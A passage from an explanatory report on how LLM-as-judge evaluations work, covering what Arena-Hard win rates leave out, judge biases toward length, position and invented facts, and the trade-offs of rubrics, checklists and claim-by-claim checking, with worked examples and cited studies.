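Preference labels, which record the better of two answers and are used to train models, have the same weakness. Keeping only the pairs with large margins would remove most of the unstable labels, since about 5% of outcomes with a margin of at least 1.5 changed on a rerun. The remaining labels could still be wrong, as the decisive win for the failing program shows. Yorke also warns that when both answers are correct, training on the label may make a model prefer a style of presentation, though no experiment has tested this.

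Release checks can also depend on single verdicts, if a company requires a new model to pass on particular prompts. If only wins count as passes, the model would fail many more prompts after a switch to label-only output, because the switch more than doubles the number of ties.

For these uses, an evaluator can repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single trial at the default temperature matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 trials. Unstable outcomes are mostly close calls, so it makes sense to repeat those comparisons most often. A majority vote removes random variation but leaves any bias in place.

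## What a win rate does not record

A win rate leaves out five things that someone reading the score might want to know:

- Adequacy: whether either answer was good enough to use.
- Severity: how serious the faults were in the answers that lost.
- Cause: whether accuracy, coverage, tone, length or something else decided the verdicts.
- Disagreement: whether readers with different needs would have made the same choice.
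- Variety: whether the candidate keeps writing much the same thing.

These are questions of construct validity, or whether a measure represents what matters about the thing it is supposed to measure. A win rate can measure one judge's preferences well and still be a poor guide to whether a system's summaries are fit to publish. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring problems with tasks and scoring that undermined the conclusions people drew from the benchmarks.

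### Both answers can be bad

A candidate can win with a summary of the Omagh article that gives the wrong opening date if the baseline's summary is worse. A tie doesn't show whether the summaries are good either, because "about the same" is the right label whether both are excellent or both are useless. Chatbot Arena's voters can choose "both are bad", but Arena-Hard's judge has no such label.

A simple model shows how much this hides. Suppose the judge always prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one, and otherwise picks at random. If c is the share of the candidate's answers that are acceptable and b is the baseline's share, then

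win rate = 50% + (c − b)/2.

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two shares, so very different candidates can get the same score:

| Baseline's acceptable answers | Candidate's acceptable answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% |

An evaluator could estimate b by having people check the baseline's answers, which they would need to do only once because those answers never change. But real judges also prefer some acceptable answers to others, so the formula would give only a rough estimate of c.

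### A clumsy sentence and an invented fact

Two systems each summarize 100 articles, and each wins 60 comparisons with the baseline and loses 40. The first loses because its wording is clumsy, and the second because it invents facts. Both have a plain win rate of 60%, but an editor could fix the first system's weaker summaries in a minute and would have to check every claim in the second's.

Arena-Hard gives strong verdicts triple weight, which can separate two systems that each win 60% of their comparisons. Suppose all the wins are slight, the first system's losses are slight and due to clumsy wording, and the second system's losses are strong because it makes things up. The first system still scores 60%, while the second scores 60/(60 + 3 × 40), or 33%.

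That result depends on what the judge does with the 40 summaries that contain inventions:

| Verdicts on the 40 summaries with invented facts | Second system's score |
|---|---|
| 40 strong losses | 33% |
| 20 strong losses, 20 slight losses | 43% |
| 20 strong losses, 20 slight wins | 57% |
| 40 ties, because the baseline invented facts too | 80% |

In the third row, the judge misses half of the invented facts and favors the extra detail. The second system then scores almost as well as the first, although its summaries are unchanged from the first row. In the last row, a system that invents facts in 40% of its summaries scores 80%.

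You couldn't tell even from a win rate of 33% that a system makes things up. A system that never did, but narrowly lost two-thirds of its comparisons, would get the same score.

### Do judges notice invented facts?

The evidence is mixed and varies with the judge and the kind of document. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested judges on 2,000 pairs of answers and summaries that models wrote from a supplied text. Judges were supposed to prefer the response that sticks to the text. If both do, the more complete one is better, and if they are equally complete, the more concise one is. Some pairs also test whether the judge recognizes when a model should have declined to answer. In one pair, both responses correctly report that the Minnesota Timberwolves won the first pick in the 2015 basketball draft, but one adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers that the text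 doesn't support.

The best judge, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly in both answer orders 55.3% of the time (its "consistent accuracy"), compared with 25% for guessing. The 55.3% covers all the criteria, so it doesn't measure how many inventions o1 missed. More recent judges are also far better at finding errors, at least on the technical questions in JudgeBench.

Results for newer judges of summaries are more encouraging. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five language models judged summaries written by people and by the same five models, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons with each model's, and all the judges rated them higher on faithfulness to the source. People who rated the summaries reached similar conclusions, so the judges apparently noticed when a summary was less faithful. However, the judges had to consider faithfulness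 as a separate criterion, which Arena-Hard's judge doesn't. A higher average rating also doesn't show how many invented details the judges caught.

Clinical summaries seem harder to judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes judges as unreliable at detecting invented facts in these summaries. In some cases, the judges' scores matched expert ratings less well than BERTScore did. The review also found that judges of medical text sometimes misdescribe an answer or invent a flaw in it. A judge can therefore miss an invented fact in one summary and give another a strong loss for something it never said.

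### What decided the verdict

A single preference can also combine opposite results on different qualities. If a developer saw only that a model had lost to the human summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, they wouldn't know that its prose compared well but its content needed work.

Sometimes a verdict has little to do with any stated criterion. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, length probably decided many verdicts and position decided others. It is hard to tell from the summaries which verdicts depended on position, even from how similar they are. On a scale where 1 means the two texts are the same, pairs decided by position had an average similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for pairs on which judges chose the same summary in both orders.

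Another option is to ask the judge for its verdict on each criterion. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this with Arena-Hard's 500 original prompts and four judges. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using five labels for each, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers converted the labels to numbers and tested how well the five criterion scores predicted the overall one. Their basic formula is

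o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + error,

where o is the overall score, each f is the score on one criterion, and each β is the weight that makes the predictions fit best. The share of variation that the criteria explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²,

where ô is the predicted score and ō is the average. If the overall verdict were always the average of the five criteria, R² would be 1. If it had nothing to do with them, R² would be close to 0. A second formula adds squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the criteria interact, and the researchers use whichever R² is higher. The table shows what remains unexplained. "Reasoning" refers to the models' built-in reasoning mode.

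| Judge | Variation the criteria don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own criteria. That is probably true of DeepSeek-R1-32B, but their method can also make a judge that does follow its criteria appear not to.

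The main difficulty is that the judge is instructed to weight the criteria to suit each task, while the formula uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose a judge decides coding prompts entirely on correctness and writing prompts entirely on style. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the correctness and style scores are unrelated and vary equally, the best formula gives each criterion a weight of one half. Its R² is only 0.5, even though the criteria determined every verdict. The paper describes a way to fit separate weights to groups of similar questions, but the figures in the table don't use it.

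Missing data could also raise the unexplained share. When a program couldn't extract a verdict, the researchers recorded "no preference". This happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion verdicts in the first two groups of candidates, and for 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's. If the program found the overall verdict but not the criterion verdicts, the overall verdict would look unexplained. But missing data can't fully explain the result, because QwQ-32B had less than 1% missing in one group and still left more than half of the variation unexplained.

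None of the four judges is close to the current state of the art, and the five criteria differ from those in Arena-Hard's instructions, so the figures don't show how much today's official judges depart from their criteria.

Feuer and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, so an answer or model that did well on one nearly always did well on the others. They call this factor collapse, because five scores this closely correlated contain little more information than one.

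Some of this overlap is real, because the candidates ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that a fair judge would put near the bottom on almost every criterion. People also let a general impression affect their scores on separate criteria, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this effect in 12 models that graded student essays. The measure is the correlation that remains between criteria after allowing for essay quality and grader strictness, so essays that are good all round don't inflate it.

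An initial comparison suggested that the halo effect was at least as strong in the models as in trained human graders. When Sunkavalli repeated the comparison with models and humans grading the same essays under the same rules, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human graders. Having the model score each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect. In Feuer and colleagues' test, separate scoring changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models mostly the same.

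Their last criticism concerns the conversion to a ranking. For Arena-Hard's final scores, R² was 0.998, which they take as evidence that the Bradley–Terry model hides the disorder in the individual verdicts. Averaging is a more likely explanation. When every candidate faces the same baseline, the Bradley–Terry model simply returns the weighted win rate, and averages over 500 prompts are much less noisy than single verdicts. The regression may also have had very few data points. If it used one score per model, as seems likely, 12 models would be too few for the second formula, whose 21 coefficients could fit any 12 scores perfectly.

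### Readers who want different things

A parent reading about the Omagh campus may want to know only when it opens, while a local taxpayer may want to know why it is late. Suppose the candidate's short summaries always give the date, the baseline's always give the reason, and 60% of readers want the date. If readers voted, the candidate would win 60% of the time. A judge that always picked the summary most readers prefer would give it a 100% win rate. Neither figure shows that the candidate always leaves out what the same 40% of readers want. A 60% win rate could also come from a candidate whose summaries every reader prefers on 60% of articles.

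This kind of disagreement is common for open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, whereas most preference datasets collect only a few opinions per pair. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly across all the options. The researchers measure disagreement as

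1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes.

The minority's share of the vote is 0 for a pair of responses with a unanimous vote and 0.48 for a pair with a vote of 13 to 12. In a win rate, a judge's verdict on either pair could count as one win.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the human votes with scores from language models, including four LLM judges. The scores matched average human preferences less well on pairs where people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good. Some of this drop comes from how they chose the pairs. When people split evenly, their average preference is close to zero on every pair, which leaves little variation for the scores to match. The result is still relevant to Arena-Hard, because its judge has to choose one of five labels and cannot report that half of readers would strongly prefer one answer and half the other.

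### Writing the same story again

Arena-Hard collects one answer to each prompt, and its judge compares one pair of answers at a time. A candidate's win rate would therefore be the same even if it wrote the same story every time someone made the same request. This matters much more to a teacher who wants 30 different stories for a class than to someone who wants only one.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts that allow many good responses. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. To compare answers, they used a small model trained on human judgments, which agreed with people on 79% of test pairs.

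In one example, GPT-4o was asked which car was best to buy in 2023, and it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers shown. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a car buyer may want a consistent answer, but consistency is less useful in brainstorming or fiction.

They combine variety and quality in a measure of usefulness for someone who keeps asking for more. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, and an answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing. For k answers, the measure is

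utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i out of 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it is a repeat. Zhang and colleagues use p = 0.8 and k = 10.

Suppose one model gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8, and another gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 5. A judge that sees one answer from each will prefer the first model every time. But the first model's utility is only 1.8, because its nine repeated answers add nothing, while the second's is 5. A win rate corresponds to the case where p is close to zero, in which the user stops after one answer and the first model ranks higher.

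| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families did better when only the first answer counted, but their utility fell faster as users asked for more answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers in the table, but its utility was still low because many of them were poor.

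Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. If the candidate's and the baseline's answers share the same idea, the judge can only choose between two versions of it.

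Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so the excess is real but much smaller than the original comparison suggested. The current text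 of *Artificial Hivemind* now includes the caveat that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors for time mostly fell into two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models using a river and 13.6% a weaver. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Neither team compared the models with a matched group of people, who might also favour rivers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

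The variety of a model's answers also depends on the request. When Zhang and colleagues showed three models their earlier answers and asked for a different one, the models roughly matched the variety of human writers. Among the answers Schaeffer and colleagues could classify, asking for a less predictable metaphor reduced the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly.

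These studies measure repetition on a single request. On a creative-writing benchmark, a candidate could also use the same plot for 250 different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues' data offer only a weak check for this. Answers by one model to different requests had an average similarity of 0.111, barely higher than the 0.109 for answers by different models. But this measure mostly reflects topic, so it could miss a plot that appears in both a space story and a ghost story.

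### What explanations and category scores recover

Arena-Hard keeps the judge's written explanations, which contain some of what the win rate leaves out. In Jeong and colleagues' test with misleading pairs, a reader of the explanations could have found most of the wrong verdicts, because the judge had usually described the bad answer's fault correctly. A developer of the summarizer that invents facts could read the explanations for all 40 losses in an afternoon and see that invented facts were the usual reason.

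The explanations can only include faults that the judge noticed. If the judge missed half of the inventions, reading the explanations for the losses would reveal at most 20 of the 40, and some of the rest might be in summaries that won. The developer would have to check summaries against their articles to find the ones the judge missed.

A judge's stated reason may also not be the real reason for its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare a language model's summary with one by an older system that copies sentences from the source. They showed the same pairs without labels, with correct labels, with swapped labels, and with a meaningless but official-looking badge. The labels and badges affected the judges' explanations as well as their choices. They also looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same, so that a change of verdict couldn't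 account for the change in explanation.

Arena-Hard avoids this problem because it doesn't tell the judge which model wrote each answer. But a judge that rewrites its reasons to fit a label could also rewrite them to fit a preference for longer answers or for answers in a certain position. Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the judge first write notes with quotations from the source, then score and rank the summaries using only those notes.

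Separate win rates for each category show where a candidate is stronger or weaker. A candidate with 60% overall might have 80% on coding, 60% on mathematics and 40% on creative writing. A publisher who saw these scores would have reason to choose another model, but wouldn't learn what was wrong with the stories. Category scores are also less precise because they use fewer prompts. With 750 independent prompts and no ties, the margin of error around 50% is about 3.6 points, compared with 6.2 points for a category of 250.

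| Missing information | What explanations add | What category win rates add |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Some, if the judge mentions that both answers fail | Nothing |
| Severity | The faults that the judge noticed | Where losses are concentrated, but not how serious they are |
| Cause | The judge's stated reason, which may not be the real one | The kind of prompt, but not the quality that decided it |
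| Disagreement | Little, since they give one judge's view | Differences between kinds of request, but not between readers |
| Variety | Almost nothing, since each covers one pair | Nothing |

Publishing the number of verdicts with each of the five labels would also help show how severe the losses are, and it requires no new data. The counts would distinguish the summarizer with 40 strong losses in 100 verdicts from one with 67 slight losses in 100, although both score 33%. Measuring variety does require new data, because a benchmark with one answer per prompt has no second answer to compare with the first.

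## Rubrics, checklists and claim-by-claim checking

Arena-Hard's judge writes down its reasons, but only its preference affects the score. An evaluator can instead ask narrower questions and base the score on the answers. The four main ways to do this are to score each criterion separately, go through a checklist of yes-or-no questions, apply a weighted rubric written for the prompt, or check the text claim by claim.

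A developer can learn more about what to fix from any of the four than from a win rate. Comparison seems better for ranking systems of similar quality, but its advantage is probably smaller than the headline results suggest.

### One example under five methods

Suppose two systems summarize this invented news item:

> Harbour Street library will reopen on 3 March after a £4 million roof repair. Its children's room will stay closed until June. The council paid for the repair by selling a car park.

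- Fluent summary: "Readers can return to Harbour Street library on 3 March, and its children's room will follow in June, after a £4 million roof repair funded by a national grant."
- Plain summary: "Harbour Street library will reopen on 3 March. Its roof repair cost £4 million. The council sold a car park to pay for it."

The fluent summary invents the national grant. The plain one is accurate but leaves out the children's room.

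A pairwise comparison outputs one label. The judge might choose the plain summary if it detects the invented grant, but would probably choose the fluent one if it doesn't.

A judge that scores each criterion from 1 to 5 might give the fluent summary 2 for accuracy, 4 for coverage and 5 for readability, and the plain summary 5, 4 and 3 on the same criteria. The developer of the fluent system can then see that accuracy is the problem, but not which statement is wrong.

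A checklist could ask four questions:

1. Does the summary give the reopening date?
2. Does it say that the children's room will open later?
3. Does the source support every statement?
4. Is the summary clear and free of language errors?

The fluent summary fails the third question and the plain one fails the second, so both score 75%. An invented fact therefore counts the same as a missing detail.

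A weighted rubric can treat them differently. Suppose it gives 5 points for the date, 3 for the children's room and 2 for clarity, and deducts 6 for an unsupported statement. The fluent summary then scores 4 out of 10 and the plain one 7.

A claim-by-claim check first compares each claim in a summary with the source. The source supports three of the fluent summary's four claims and all three of the plain summary's. The check then counts how many of the source's key facts each summary includes. The source has four (the date, the repair and its cost, the children's room, and the sale of the car park), and each summary includes three.

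| Method | Fluent summary | Plain summary | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise verdict | Wins or loses | Loses or wins | Which summary the judge prefers |
| Criterion scores | Accuracy 2, coverage 4, readability 5 | Accuracy 5, coverage 4, readability 3 | Which quality is weak |
| Checklist | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Which requirement failed |
| Weighted rubric | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Which requirement failed and how much it counts |
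| Claim check | 3 of 4 claims supported, 3 of 4 key facts | 3 of 3 claims supported, 3 of 4 key facts | Which statement is false and which fact is missing |

Developers can use these results, collected over a few hundred articles, to decide what to fix. If the fluent system often gets funding wrong, its developer could add a step that deletes any statement about money that the source doesn't support. If the plain system keeps leaving out exceptions and delays, its developer could ask for them in the prompt.

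### Scores for each criterion

Scoring each criterion separately is the smallest change from giving one overall score. It can reveal opposite strengths, as in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, where human summaries were stronger in content and machine summaries in form.

These scores are more trustworthy on some criteria than others. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the same five models and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, which is 88% of the correlation between people. On two criteria that were more subjective, that percentage was only 58% and 66%.

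*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found an even larger difference between criteria. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gemma 3's alpha with experts was 0.65 on whether summaries were consistent with their sources, but below zero on fluency. The other judge, Qwen 3.5, was also below zero on fluency. Both judges gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did, and alpha penalizes such a difference even if the raters rank the texts similarly.

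The judges' internal activity held more information about fluency than their scores did. Simple models trained to predict the experts' ratings from that activity reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60. But most evaluators see only the scores, so they should check a judge against experts on each criterion, since good agreement on one may not carry over to the rest.

### Checklists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, replace broad scores with many small questions. Their procedure has three stages:

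1. People choose the qualities to assess and break each into parts. Fluency, for example, becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. People write yes-or-no questions for each part, with "yes" always meaning better. GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, then removes any that repeat others or don't fit the quality. A question about spelling, for instance, leads to one about the spelling of names.
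3. The judge answers the questions in groups, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. A text with 15 out of 20 scores 0.75.

Lee and colleagues tested 12 judge models on 1,600 summaries with human ratings and compared the checklist with G-Eval, the scoring method that did well in Liusie and colleagues' tests. The table shows how well the judges in each group agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

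| Judges | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Large open models | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| GPT models | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Small open models | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Agreement with human ratings improved less evenly. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. For a judge that already agrees well with human ratings, the main benefit of a checklist is that the results change less when the judge is replaced.

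Most of the correlation seems to come from the questions people wrote. Removing the ones GPT-4o added lowered the average only from 0.48 to 0.46. A small team may therefore do almost as well with a short list written by someone who knows the task as with a long one.

Yes-or-no answers suit short texts best. Lee and colleagues point out that a long text can be coherent in its first half and confused in its second, and neither "yes" nor "no" describes it well. An evaluator could ask about each part separately, but this would require more answers.

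### Weighted rubrics for each prompt

A general checklist for summaries wouldn't include a question about the children's room, because that question applies to only one article. Some benchmarks therefore use a separate rubric for each prompt. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which covers medical conversations.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, describe how this works in law, using tasks from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts write the rubric for each task, and other experts review it. Some criteria add points for structure, style and substance. Others take points away for invented or irrelevant material. Dividing the total by the maximum gives a score that doesn't depend on a baseline:

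score = (points earned − points deducted) / maximum points.

The judge then decides whether a text meets each criterion. *PRBench* (2025) tested this on answers to 101 professional tasks, using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that allows for chance. GPT-4.1's average kappa with two experts was 0.605, about the same as the experts' 0.589 with each other. On answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, *BLUEX v2* (2026) found a kappa of 0.64 to 0.69 between the judge and two reviewers, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers. The judge's kappa was slightly higher than in PRBench but fell short of the reviewers', who agreed with each other more than PRBench's experts did.

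Judges also differ in strictness. Most of the judging errors in *BLUEX v2* came from marking criteria as met when people said they weren't. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found the opposite for research plans. When people said a plan failed a criterion, three judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they also failed plans on many criteria that people said were met. Strictness won't change the ranking if a judge applies it equally to every system, but it does change how many texts reach a fixed pass mark. An evaluator who sets a pass mark should therefore first compare the judge's decisions with an expert's.

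### Checking claims against the source

For summaries, an evaluator can calculate two percentages:

faithfulness = claims the source supports / all claims in the summary

coverage = key facts in the summary / all key facts in the source

An evaluator needs to measure both faithfulness and coverage. A summary consisting of one true sentence has 100% faithfulness but may have very low coverage. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) confirmed that metrics designed for one don't capture the other. Even together, the two percentages don't measure conciseness, because a copy of the whole article would score 100% on both.

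Each step can introduce errors. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) split hospital discharge summaries into single facts, checked each one against the patient's earlier records, and looked for the same fact in other summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 then audited a sample without seeing the original labels and agreed with 88% of 797 decisions about whether the records supported a fact. This agreement shows that the method is fairly consistent, but the auditor was also a language model, so both could have made the same mistakes.

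An unsupported claim may still be correct. A doctor may have inferred it correctly or recorded it in a document that the checker didn't receive. Developers should therefore review unsupported claims before counting them as errors, especially when the source is incomplete.

The percentages also depend on how finely the checker divides the text. If it counts the library's roof repair and its cost as separate claims, the fluent summary has four supported claims out of five, and its faithfulness rises from 75% to 80% though the text is unchanged. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model extracted 14. The systems' scores varied with the model that did the checking, but their rankings stayed stable. Comparing percentages makes sense only when the same model extracted the claims.

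The best checker may also vary with the type of document. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared automatic faithfulness checks with human labels in six domains. FineSurE, which uses a language model, was the most stable across domains and did best in four, including meetings and interviews, but other methods did better in the other two.

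### Lawyers try both methods

The most direct comparison of rubrics and pairwise judging comes from Yang and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by asking for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. Each of 51 lawyers then scored three responses with the expert rubric on some tasks and compared three responses in pairs on others.

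| Measure | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better response ranked higher, per judgment | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per assessment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The first two rows look very different because the second combines many lawyers' judgments. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The rank correlation shows how accurate a large panel would be, while the first row is closer to the accuracy of one lawyer.

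Length explains much of the advantage. The better responses were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which response was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better responses. If the same share applied to all the comparisons, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. Rubric scores may also depend on length, and a longer legal analysis may be better, so this calculation doesn't overturn the result, but it leaves much less evidence that comparison captures subtle qualities that rubrics miss.

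How the researchers varied quality may also have favoured comparison. The prompts varied general qualities such as nuance, while the rubrics listed particular points for each task. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often weren't measuring what had changed.

All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested also identified the better response more often by comparing responses than by using the rubric. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at an average of 0.375 when both compared responses and 0.200 when both used the rubric.

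### Separating close systems

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tested how much the choice of judge affects each method. Several judges gave each answer one overall score from 0 to 5. In a smaller test that reused some of the answers, four judges compared answers from 12 systems with those from a GPT-4o mini baseline, in both orders.

If different judges favour different systems, adding prompts won't solve the problem. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the highest possible reliability is

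V / (V + D),

where V is how much systems' true scores vary and D is how much judges disagree about particular systems. A value of 1 would mean that the choice of judge made no difference.

The limit for scoring ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across four sets of prompts with all nine judges, and from 0.80 to 0.93 with the six current ones. The limit for comparison was higher, at 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1), but its lead over current judges scoring the best set of prompts was small.

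Even with a limit of 0.986, one judge may not be able to separate close systems. The systems in the comparison test had win rates from 10% to 87%, so V was very large. Anand's figure for D is 0.0011, so even with unlimited prompts, the smallest difference one judge could reliably detect is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 percentage points. With Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, Anand puts it at 10.1 points. Smaller differences can be real for the judge that produced them, but another judge may not agree.

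Anand's scoring test used one overall score, so it isn't evidence against checklists or detailed rubrics. Zhong and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because they used the same six criteria both for scoring and for comparisons. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, computed within each field, ranged from 0.52 to 0.82. In three fields, the expert-derived hypotheses ranked three places higher under scoring than under comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped out of the top two.

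Zhong and colleagues checked the comparison ranking by having experts judge 1,500 pairs. The experts' ranking had a tau of 0.90 with the judge's, though only 0.53 in biomedical science. This supports the comparison ranking, but because the experts also made comparisons, it doesn't show that they would reject the ranking from scoring.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) tested a claim check that listed about 12 key facts for each question and compared how many of them two answers contained. The key-fact score agreed with people in 54.7% of the 1,714 cases where they preferred the first answer. People care about more than the number of facts, so developers shouldn't rely on claim checks to predict votes, or on votes to remove false statements.

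### What a list can miss

A rubric covers only the qualities its writer thought of. A story can meet every requirement and still be dull, and a legal argument can include every required point without being persuasive. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that rubrics can also miss fundamental errors. An evaluator can reduce the problem by first having experts compare some texts and explain their preferences, then adding those reasons to the rubric. A final criterion for "anything else important" also helps, but it brings back the open-ended judgment the rubric was supposed to replace.

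Clearer wording doesn't necessarily help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human examples made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Clearer instructions can lead every judge to apply the same wrong interpretation.

### Who chooses the weights?

The weights in a rubric are partly arbitrary. In the library example, a penalty of 6 points for an invented fact puts the plain summary ahead, a penalty of 3 produces a tie, and a penalty of 2 puts the fluent summary ahead.

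In practice, weights sometimes matter less than this. *CriterAlign* (2026) used scores on separate criteria to predict which of two pieces of code people would prefer. Accuracy was 47.5% with equal weights and 49.6% with weights chosen by a language model. Penalties had a larger effect in one of Yang and colleagues' tests. Removing them made little difference to the lawyers' rankings but greatly improved GPT-5.4's rankings, because the model had deducted too many points from the better responses.

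Win rates also depend on how much each quality counts, but Arena-Hard leaves that weighting to its judge. A rubric's weights are public, so a reader who thinks invented facts deserve a larger penalty can change the weights and recalculate the scores for the same answers.

### High scores and overlapping criteria

Scores can still bunch near the top if most systems meet most criteria. The solution is more demanding criteria, or prompts that produce larger differences between systems. Better scoring instructions can also help. When Anand replaced a general scoring prompt with MT-Bench's prompt, which uses a 1–10 scale and includes some reference answers, the share of score variation due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The number of judges needed for reliable scores fell from 18 to 3.

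Bunched scores can still be useful. If 98 out of 100 summaries meet every safety requirement, a developer mainly needs to see the two that failed. Removing the requirements because they don't separate systems would hide those failures.

Criteria can also overlap. Feuer and colleagues found that scores on different criteria were closely correlated, and adding up such scores may mostly count one general impression several times. Similarly, a checklist with three questions about grammar and one about accuracy gives grammar three times the weight. Removing repeated questions, as Lee and colleagues do, helps with this. Scoring each criterion in a separate call is not a reliable fix for correlated scores, because Feuer and colleagues concluded from their own test that scoring the criteria together did not cause the correlation.

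### What the detail costs

CheckEval asked about 100 questions per summary but kept the cost down by asking several at once. Judging all 1,600 summaries with GPT-4 Turbo, the most expensive judge, cost about $66, or 4 cents per summary. GPT-4o cost a third as much, and GPT-4o mini cost $1.30, less than a tenth of a cent per summary.

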